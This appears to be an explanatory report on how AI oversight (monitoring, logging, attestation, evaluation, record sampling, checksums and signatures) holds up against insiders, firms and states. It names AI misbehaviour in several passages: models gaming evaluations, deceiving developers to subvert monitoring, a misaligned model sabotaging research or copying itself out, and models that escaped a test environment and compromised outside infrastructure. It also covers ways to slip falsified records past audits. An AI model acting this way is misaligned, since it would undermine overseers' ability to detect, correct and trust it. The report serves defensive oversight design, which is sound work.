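# How AI oversight holds up against error, insiders, firms and states

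## Four oversight mechanisms and what they were built to catch

AI oversight is the practice of checking what AI systems and the companies behind them do, so that somebody can act when things go wrong. The overseer is whoever relies on the evidence, whether a company's own safety team, an auditor, a regulator or another state. The overseen party is the person, company, state or AI system the overseer checks. A company is often both, because it oversees its models while a regulator oversees it.

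Overseers have four main tools. Monitoring means watching activity as it happens and raising an alarm. Logging means keeping a record of activity to examine later. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about what software or configuration it is running. Evaluation means testing a model, or auditing an organisation, to find out what it can do and what it does. Engineers built most of these tools to catch accidents, such as a crashed server or a careless operator. Attestation came out of computer security, but it too rests on assumptions about who holds the machine. Overseers now want to use all four against people, firms and governments that do not want to be caught, and it is far from clear that the tools will work for that purpose.

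### What goes in, what comes out and who decides

A company may run a coding agent, an AI system that works through a software task by itself, inside its network. A second AI model monitors the agent by reading the commands it runs and its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that current models produce, and scoring each step for signs of trouble. If the score passes a threshold, an on-call engineer gets an alert and decides whether to halt the agent. Taylor, summarising *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors currently have. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of protection, since it works when harmful actions look plainly harmful, and many don't.

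Suppose the engineer misses the alert, and three weeks later another company complains of an intruder in its servers. The investigation now depends on the log. If it holds the agent's instructions, outputs and commands, with the time and model version for each, an investigator can rebuild the session. Managers and lawyers then use the reconstruction to decide whether they have an incident to report and what to repair. Taylor counts logging among the neglected areas of oversight research. Even a complete log is not always enough, because auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditor can recognise what happened, as Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Adding a second reader can help if the first was tired, but not if neither understands the system.

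Attestation is a narrower check that identifies the software a server loads when it starts up. Suppose a company encrypts its model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and wants to release the decryption key only to servers running approved software. When a server starts up, a protected part of its processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads. The company's key-release program then sends the server a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint together, using a secret key that only it should hold. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on the approved list, the program releases the decryption key. Usually no person reads any of this. The signed statement doesn't show whether the software is any good or what other machines are doing.

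An evaluation comes before a decision to release or use a model. Testers might give a new model a few hundred hacking exercises on practice networks and count how many it completes. They produce a score and a written judgement of how much the model would help a real attacker, and senior managers read both before deciding whether to release the model and with what safeguards. When the subject is an organisation, an auditor uses documents and interviews instead, and reports whether the organisation followed its own procedures.

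Monitors and evaluators of AI systems use the same information, which UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides into a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions on the outside world and its messages to other AI systems.

### A guarantee is a promise plus assumptions

A claim such as "The monitor catches nine harmful actions in ten" is a guarantee only when it comes with the assumptions under which it holds. Here, the assumptions are that the harmful actions resemble those in the test set, that the agent's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and that an engineer answers the alert. Manheim and Homewood turn this into a form where developers record, for each method of supervision, the risk it addresses, the "feasibility conditions" that make it workable, and the ways it can fail.

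An assumption behind an oversight mechanism can stop being true even if the mechanism hasn't changed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. The plan stops working when somebody uses the car to transport children. UK AISI researchers see the same danger for AI models. Drawing on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and their own analysis, they identified more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade as developers change how they build and train models. In a summary, Taylor therefore asks developers to name the properties their safety claims depend on and to forecast whether those properties will last. Developers do not routinely track many of them, so UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

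Tools built for accidents tend to share four assumptions, which people seldom write down because in ordinary engineering they are nearly always true.

A reviewer who reads one session in a hundred will eventually find a bug that affects thousands of sessions, because the bug occurs whether or not a session is reviewed. But a person who knows which sessions go unread can misbehave only in those.

Oversight that relies on records assumes they are truthful. A program that crashes doesn't alter its log first, but an administrator with something to hide might. Manheim and Homewood note that firms also have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them. Not looking is harder for an overseer to detect, because it leaves no false record to find.

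Oversight assumes that the party under inspection does not control the equipment that produces the evidence. Whether that holds depends on custody, meaning physical possession of the machines or records from which the evidence comes. A factory inspector brings their own gauge, but in AI the company under inspection usually owns or rents the servers, runs the logging software and employs the people who maintain both.

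The last assumption is that a system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A bridge carries a test load just as it carries traffic, but an AI model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation gaming. Taylor reports that this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits, which look for aims or habits that the developer did not intend. The experts whom AISI interviewed disagreed about how much weight to give evidence from "honeypots", staged situations in which a model has an opportunity to misbehave. This assumption can fail without a human adversary, so it deserves checking even where everybody at the company is honest.

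This follows an older division between safety engineering, which deals with accidents, and security engineering, which deals with malice. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same action one time in a hundred, so adding the second monitor cuts the miss rate tenfold, which is good safety engineering. But an opponent who discovers one kind of harmful action that both monitors miss will use it every time, and the miss rate for those attacks is 100 per cent. Measuring the average miss rate more precisely would not reveal this problem. Security engineers therefore ask what the opponent knows, what the opponent can reach and what resources an attempt would require.

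Taylor advises combining several kinds of oversight that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. This is sound advice against accidents, and it also helps against opponents, provided that one person holding the passwords to all of them counts as a shared reason for failure. Current guidance focuses more on accidents. Manheim and Homewood list failure modes for technical controls, human controls and testing before deployment, including gaps in the specification, alert fatigue, boredom, fading skills and a bias towards failures that are easy to test. Only one entry, "adversarial bypass", involves an opponent.

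### Detecting and preventing

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures that act before or during an operation to prevent failure. They use "oversight" for measures that work afterwards, or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid future ones. A rule that blocks an agent from the open internet is a control, while a weekly review that finds the agent tried to get there is oversight.

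Monitoring can detect harm or help prevent it, but prevention also requires a control that someone has the understanding, authority and time to use. Time is often short. Nobody can supervise a fuel injector stroke by stroke, and Manheim and Homewood think that real-time human review of AI-written changes to complex software is not meaningful either, since even the people who develop such software often don't understand what a change will do. Automatic safeguards can fill some of the gap. UK AISI, for example, describes protocols that block a suspicious output, roll it back or have the model produce another. AISI's experts also disagreed about whether such measures will be enough to prevent harm.

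When prevention fails, how much detection helps depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. A bank that spots a fraud in time can reverse the payment, but a company that discovers that its model's weights were stolen cannot get the copies back. Detection can still help the company fix the security flaw, warn other firms and deter the next thief.

Deterrence works only on someone who minds being caught, and that varies with the adversary. Four tiers cover the range. Honest error means people and systems that fail without intending to and conceal nothing. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it. A well-resourced firm can shape the evidence at its source, because it owns the equipment, pays the record-keepers and influences what an auditor gets to see. A state can add intelligence services, legal compulsion and control of the territory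 where the equipment stands. (RAND, an American research institute, sorts attackers more finely, into five classes.)

### Duties to log, test and report in late 2026

Company safety frameworks came first. They set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, what level of capability triggers extra safeguards and how the developer will respond to incidents. The big developers adopted these frameworks voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, then made them compulsory for the largest firms. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send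 the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

Developers of any size that train such models must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. Cal OES receives reports through a confidential portal that the public can also use, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The definition of an incident is narrow, and most of it requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test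 designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that escapes its test environment and hurts nobody may therefore not count unless it also deceived its developer.

The 15 days run from discovery, so a developer with weak monitoring discovers less and has less to report. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state can penalize a lie but has few ways to detect one. Contrary evidence would most plausibly come from employees, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations.

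*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the design as companies devising and disclosing their own practices while government bodies check their claims. That checking is still limited. California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), one creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and the other a register of auditors that starts in 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. In November, state officials recommended compulsory independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law. New York and Illinois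 have their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator more powers. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. The Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it directly and order corrective measures, as 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines run up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.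 Direct access is the most important of these powers, because it means the Office does not have to rely on the company's own test results. So far the Office has started with formal requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

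The Act's logging duty takes effect later. Article 12 will require "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, to record events automatically over their lifetime. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, cites delayed technical standards as one reason.

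An incident in July 2026 gave an early look at how reporting works in practice. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident both publicly and to the AI Office. They consider it reportable under the Act and warn that future incidents may not be. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. In both accounts, the regulator learned of it from the company it was supposed to oversee.

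## Deciding who the adversary is

Judging an oversight tool starts with describing the adversary it has to withstand. A usable description covers the adversary's resources (people, skill, time and money), their access (what they can reach without breaking in) and whether they have custody of the machines and records. Labels such as "malicious actor" are too vague to help.

A criminal gang with a million dollars has to break into the network before it can change a line in the log of a coding agent's actions. A system administrator with no budget could change that line the same day, and the company that owns the server can arrange never to record it.

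### RAND's five classes of attacker

The usual scale for an attacker's resources comes from RAND (2024), which studied how to protect a model's weights from theft. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class describes one operation, so the budget is what the attacker spends on that target. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is a set of defences against attackers of that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to the theft of research ideas.

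| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting position | What the matching level offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely thwart most of their efforts |
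| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has far less | $1 million | Syndicates: major infrastructure, no access. Insiders: significant access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
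| OC5: top-priority operations by the same powers | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them |

Each class includes everything that the classes below it can do. The labels are only examples, and the figures take precedence over them.

RAND says that defences at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" attacks. For SL5, the highest level, it says only that somebody could plausibly claim this, which is weaker than predicting that the defences will work. RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its benchmark for that level has eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4, and some of the necessary equipment still needed development.

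RAND's experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels and disagreed deeply about the highest two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. A company that announces it has reached SL4 therefore tells the public roughly which measures it has adopted, but specialists disagree about how well those measures would work against a state.

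The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security engineers from the leading labs, wants to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), takes the OC5 operation as the adversary. Its main use case is a lab that has nearly automated its own AI research, because a rival state would have strong reasons to steal such a system or to stop the lab from having it. The draft's threat model is therefore wider than RAND's, which covers only theft of the weights. The draft also includes sabotage, and it extends to research code, training data that an attacker could poison, and model outputs that an attacker could use to build a copy.

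Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. Their draft contains no measures specifically for this threat, but they expect defences against states to cover much of it.

### Fitting the four tiers to the scale

RAND's scale covers only attackers, so it leaves out honest error. Insiders belong in OC3. A firm that sets out to steal from a rival also belongs there, because RAND lists industrial espionage under OC3, although a large firm could easily spend more than that level's $1 million budget. Money alone would not give the firm a state's legal cover or its power to intercept communications, which are the main additions in OC4.

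States fall into OC4 and OC5. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company does not have to be a national priority to become a target. Only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. The fourfold scheme has no separate tier for hobbyists or criminal gangs, and an overseer should add them wherever outsiders can reach the evidence over a network.

RAND puts a disgruntled researcher in the same class as ten professional hackers because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only in part, so SL3 includes both sets. This grouping is convenient for planning a budget but less so for an overseer, because a company could adopt most of the measures against outsiders, describe itself as close to SL3 and still have little protection against its own staff. The overseer should therefore ask which measures are missing. SL2 leaves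 insiders out altogether, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Budgets can mislead at both ends of the scale. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for OC1, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake. At the high end, RAND gives the example of a way to take over a web browser, which might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. But a state that already has one can reuse it for much less, so the full price is a poor guide to what would deter it.

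A state can also recruit someone who already works at the company. RAND's list of routes to a model's weights includes bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts rated threats of this kind as highly feasible for attackers of every class. The recruit has an insider's access and a state's money and expertise. An overseer defending against a state therefore also needs staff safeguards against insiders.

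### An outside attacker or the overseen party

RAND built its scale for companies protecting something valuable from theft. Oversight often involves the opposite problem, in which the company has the evidence and someone outside needs to check it.

A firm that wants to steal a competitor's weights needs skilled hackers or a corrupt employee, several months and some luck. If a regulator asks the same firm for its records of dangerous-capability tests, the firm can leave out an embarrassing test, or decide not to run it, with almost no effort and no hacking. None of the five classes describes this case, where the owner is the adversary, because they all measure the effort needed to get past the owner's defences.

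A high security level is therefore not evidence that a company is honest. It does help an overseer who worries about theft, since a regulator has no control over a stolen copy of a model. But the guards and isolated networks that keep out spies also keep out any inspector the company doesn't admit. The draft SL5 standard borrows its building rules from those for American facilities that hold highly classified material, and has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the site. This arrangement may be reasonable when the adversary is a foreign intelligence service, but it gives no independent assurance to a regulator who doubts the company. A separate proposed scale, the AI Assurance Levels, deals with deception by the company under audit.

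Companies and regulators mostly share the goal of preventing theft, though not always to the same degree. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, argues that AI companies invest too little in security because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a breach and fear falling behind competitors. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness for use in wartime, which does not affect the company's profits in peacetime. Companies and regulators may want opposite things where the company's own failures are concerned.

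States can take either role too. A state that steals model weights has to get past another party's defences, but a state that has agreed to limits on its AI development controls the territory and the police. It can also tell its staff what they may say to an inspector.

The adversary may also be the company's own government. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that works in secret, but RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. The same applies to evidence, so an overseer abroad who relies on a company's records should ask whether the company could refuse an official order to change them.

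### Where the leading labs stand

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's scale (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Its sources for the rating were two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

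RAND's protection against insiders begins at level 3, so a company that falls short of that level is vulnerable to its own staff as well as to the government hackers in the headlines. Mehta writes that the existing safeguards may still be effective against cybercriminals and other non-state attackers. That is compatible with Rosen's remark if the unfinished part of level 3 is the part that deals with insiders.

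By Mehta's account, Anthropic conceded something close to this in its August 2026 risk report, acknowledging that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers who use advanced techniques. This admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little to gain from understating its security. It also means the difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 matters little to anyone worried about states, since the company is short of level 4 either way.

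The ratings cover theft of weights, not oversight records. Still, an overseer should assume that a state able to reach the weights could also reach monitoring and logging systems on the same network, unless the company can show that it protects those systems separately.

What a thief could take has also become more valuable. Mehta notes that US officials had recently revealed that both companies had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs could do a lot more about security and "should frankly be required to".

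### What AI does to the price of an attack

RAND's figures for people, time and money date from 2024, when an attack on a well-run network took skilled people. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows that AI models can now do much of that work. The institute told three OpenAI models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. The network had been through a security design review, and the testers had not planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

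The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs was $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). RAND's weakest attacker, with $1,000 and several days to spend, could afford five runs at the median price.

However, the conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. So the result doesn't mean that anyone with $168 can break into a real company.

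The missing security team is perhaps the most important of these for oversight. In a real company, monitoring might expose the intruder halfway through the attack and give somebody a chance to stop it. Zero Energy tested how well a network's design keeps an attacker out when nobody is watching. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the result as a reason for organisations to reassess their resilience now.

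Safeguards may not protect for long either. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot monitor them or cut them off. On the AI Security Institute's older, easier network, open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. They can also be much cheaper. A test run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the models do not all get equally far with that many tokens. The institute also cautions that its comparison cannot predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

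The models still fail on the hardest targets. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI, gave the models tasks on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol has a success rate of 14 per cent on easy tasks and 17 per cent on hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra has rates of 63 and 39 per cent. Neither model solved any "Elite" tasks. An OC5 team, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, probably still has abilities that nobody can rent from an AI company.

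Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns (Riley, 2026). This makes it harder to sort adversaries into tiers by headcount or budget. But a lone operator with a very good model still can't order a telephone company to hand over its traffic or send police to a data centre. AI makes skilled labour cheaper without giving an outsider custody of the equipment. An overseer who defines the adversary mainly by money will have to revise the definition often.

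### Choosing a tier

The overseer has to work out how much security each tool needs from the stakes, because RAND's levels don't specify this. That means asking who would gain if the tool failed and how much, which of them could get at it, and whether the overseer could repair the damage afterwards. The right tier is usually that of the most capable adversary with a serious motive, and the case for aiming high is strongest when the damage would be permanent.

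Suppose a company logs its customer-service chatbot to correct wrong answers. Hardly anyone gains by altering the log, and customers will complain about many of the errors anyway. Honest error is a sensible tier to plan for, or the insider tier if a manager's bonus depends on the error rate. Then a regulator starts using the same log to decide whether to fine the company. The software hasn't changed, but the adversary is now the firm, which holds every record.

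A state might want the weights of a model that could automate AI research, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. The choice between planning for OC4 and OC5 depends on whether the model would be among a leading state's few top targets. Thiergart and colleagues think such a model would justify planning for OC5.

A company can sensibly protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2, because it considers the weights the more likely target.

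An overseer who plans for too weak an adversary gets false reassurance, and may not discover the mistake until after the damage. Nevo criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 security for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 does not cover crime syndicates or insiders, let alone states. The mistake also takes a long time to correct, because secure buildings and chips with the right protections take years to develop. The SL5 Task Force began with them for that reason.

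Aiming too high also has drawbacks. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to require tens of billions of dollars, and isolated networks and tighter limits on staff access could slow research. Aiming too high can even make a company less secure if the company neglects the basics. RAND generally recommends getting one level working well before investing in the next, and a shielded building does little good if an amateur can find a working password. Similarly, regulators who accept only evidence that would withstand a state may discard ordinary logs that would have exposed many accidents and some dishonest employees.

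Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now without committing to use all of them. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. This preparation reduces the pressure to guess the right tier years ahead, but someone still has to make the decision at least six months before an attack.

The choice also needs a review date. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length means the time a human expert would need. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, so an annual review would be too slow for any tier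 that depends on what outsiders can do. A tier that depends on custody needs review when the machines or the records change hands.

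## Restating a guarantee for an opponent who adapts

After choosing an adversary, the overseer has to restate the tool's guarantee for that adversary. The overseer writes down the guarantee and its assumptions, identifies which assumptions the adversary could break on purpose, and works out what the tool would still guarantee without them.

Random sampling, checksums and backup copies are good cases to practise on because engineers have used them for decades, they work well against accidents, and their guarantees are exact enough to show where an opponent would get past them.

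### Sampling records

Suppose an auditor has time to read 50 of a company's 1,000 safety test records. Whether 50 is enough depends on how many records are false.

Let N be the number of records, d the number of false ones and n the number the auditor reads. The auditor draws the n records at random, so that every possible set of n is equally likely. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n things out of N. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − d, n) of them contain only true records. The chance of missing every false record is the second number divided by the first. The detection probability, meaning the chance of drawing at least one false record, is therefore

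1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n).

To plan an audit, the auditor needs to run this calculation backwards. Let β be the chance of missing everything that the auditor is willing to accept. Any one false record escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the d false records escaped independently of each other, which is nearly true when d is small compared with N, they would all escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

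n = N(1 − β^(1/d)),

rounded up to a whole number. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (1982), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, gives this planning formula in its *Safeguards Technical Manual*.

| False records among 1,000 | Chance that 50 random checks find at least one | Checks for a 90 per cent chance (planning formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 23 |
| 10 | 40% | 206 |
| 2 | 10% | 684 |
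| 1 | 5% | 900 |

An auditor who samples the records will almost certainly find errors from a careless process that spoils one in ten, but an employee who falsifies a single record has a 95 per cent chance of going undetected. The auditor does the same work in both cases, but the employee can choose d, the number of bad records.

The IAEA's manual accepts that false entries can be innocent mistakes but assumes, for planning, that they are deliberate. It also assumes that a plant operator who wants to divert material will falsify as few containers as possible, each by as much as possible. If the operator needs an amount M and each container holds x, then d, the number of falsified containers, is M/x. In one of the manual's examples, a store holds 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium in each. To collect 8 kg, the operator would have to empty about 21 of them, and the formula gives 48 checks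 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because a bomb takes a certain amount of material, and the operator has to tamper with many containers to get it. No such minimum applies to records, where one missing test result may be the only one that mattered. In that case d is 1 and sampling is nearly useless. The auditor would do better to work out which records somebody would most want to falsify and read all of those.

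Drawing a false record only helps if the auditor recognises it as false. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines the chance of selecting a bad item with the chance of identifying it. If an auditor has a 5 per cent chance of drawing the single falsified record and spots half of all forgeries, the chance of catching it is 2.5 per cent. The operator can make a few large falsifications, which are unlikely to be selected but easy to identify, or many small ones, which are more likely to be selected but harder to identify. The IAEA calculates the detection probability across this range of options and reports the lowest.

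Bevill and colleagues work through a uranium enrichment plant with invented but realistic figures. The operator could get enough for a bomb from 75 kg of uranium-235 in the plant's enriched cylinders, but each cylinder holds only 60 kg, so the operator would have to take from at least two. The operator's best plan is to take almost everything from one enriched cylinder and the rest from the plant's depleted uranium. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8 per cent chance of picking the emptied one, and their overall chance of detecting the diversion is 11.2 per cent. Inspectors who planned for each type of cylinder separately would overlook this option.

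All these figures assume that the opponent cannot predict the sample. If an employee knows that the auditor reads every twentieth record, the detection probability falls to zero. Even a properly random sample can be predictable, because computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value, and anyone who knows the value and the program can produce the same list. The company must also hand over a fixed set of records before the auditor draws the sample, or it can alter the chosen ones before the auditor sees them.

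The set must also be complete, because N counts only the records that the company has listed, and sampling cannot find a test that nobody wrote down. The IAEA manual similarly treats material that an operator never makes available for inspection as not safeguarded.

Sometimes the overseer can choose a measurement that works however the opponent hides a violation. The manual gives the example of a plant that should have 700 units of material at the end of the year but has only 600, because the operator has secretly removed 100. If the operator enters the true figure, the books show 100 units missing. If the operator enters 700, the books balance, but the inspector finds 100 units fewer than they list. The operator can also hide 50 units with false entries and leave the other 50 as a gap in the books. The two discrepancies always add up to 100, so the inspector should check their sum. This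 works perfectly only if the inspector measures everything without error, and even then it covers only what the operator presents.

### Detecting changes to a record

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a record by a public rule and stores beside it. A simple version is the last digit of the sum of the record's digits. For a record that a model completed 412 hacking exercises, the checksum is 7. If a disk fault changes 412 to 472, the digits add up to 13, so the checksum should now be 3, and the stored 7 reveals the damage. Real checksums are longer, and a randomly garbled record will match a 32-bit checksum only about once in four billion times.

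Somebody who changes 412 to 112 on purpose can also change the checksum to match. They apply the same public rule, get 4, and write 4 in place of 7, so the altered record passes the check every time. The guarantee assumed that any change to the record would leave the checksum alone or alter it at random.

That can be a sensible assumption. In *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Liskov (2010) recalls designing a system in the 1980s that kept copies of data on several machines. She and a colleague, Brian Oki, considered checksums enough to detect damaged messages. Crashes were frequent at the time, and they deliberately did not design for malicious parties.

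In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) distinguish "random malfunction" from "malicious intelligence". They show that multiplying the message by a secret number is enough to protect against random malfunction, because a broken processor could produce the right answer only by chance. Protecting against malicious intelligence, they say, is a cryptography problem.

One cryptographic solution is a message authentication code, which the computer calculates from the record and a secret key. An outsider who changes the record cannot calculate the new code without the key. But checking the code takes the same key as making it. If the company's logging server holds the key, an administrator of that server can rewrite a record and give it a valid code. If the regulator also has the key, it can check the records, but then either side could have forged them, and a court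 could not tell which.

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other, which is enough to check a signature but not to make one. The regulator can now verify the company's records without being able to forge them. The guarantee depends on whoever guards the signing key, and Lamport and colleagues guarantee nothing about a traitor's own signature. An insider who can't reach the key can't alter a signed record unnoticed, but a firm that owns the key can sign a false record, and the signature will prove only that the record came from the firm.

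Signatures have other limits. A signed message stays valid, so an opponent can reuse an old one, and Lamport and colleagues recommend adding sequence numbers to prevent this. Signatures also depend on the opponent being unable to break the underlying mathematics. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, state this as an assumption about the opponent's computing power. The assumption should be re-examined when the opponent is a state, now that US officials say two AI companies have developed software that could break certain encryption standards.

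A longer public fingerprint stored next to the record is no better than a checksum, because an opponent who changes the record can recalculate either one. The fingerprint becomes useful when the overseer takes a copy of it away before anyone has a reason to change the record, and the protection then comes from custody of that copy.

### Keeping several copies

A company might keep its log on several servers, or replicas, so that the log survives the loss of any one of them. The replicas have to agree on what the log contains. The number of replicas the company needs depends on what a faulty one might do.

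The mildest fault is a crash, where a replica works correctly until it stops. Suppose the company has three replicas and wants to survive one crash. It cannot wait for all three to confirm each new entry, because one may have crashed, so it goes ahead once two have stored the entry. If one of those two then crashes, the other still has it. With only two replicas, the company would have to go ahead after one confirmation, and the entry could be lost if that replica then crashed. In general, surviving f crashes takes 2f + 1 replicas. Liskov gives this as the minimum for an asynchronous network, such as the internet, where a machine that does not respond may have crashed or may only be slow.

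In a Byzantine fault, a replica can do anything, including lie. The name comes from the story Lamport and colleagues use to explain the problem, in which generals around a city must agree on whether to attack. Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which.

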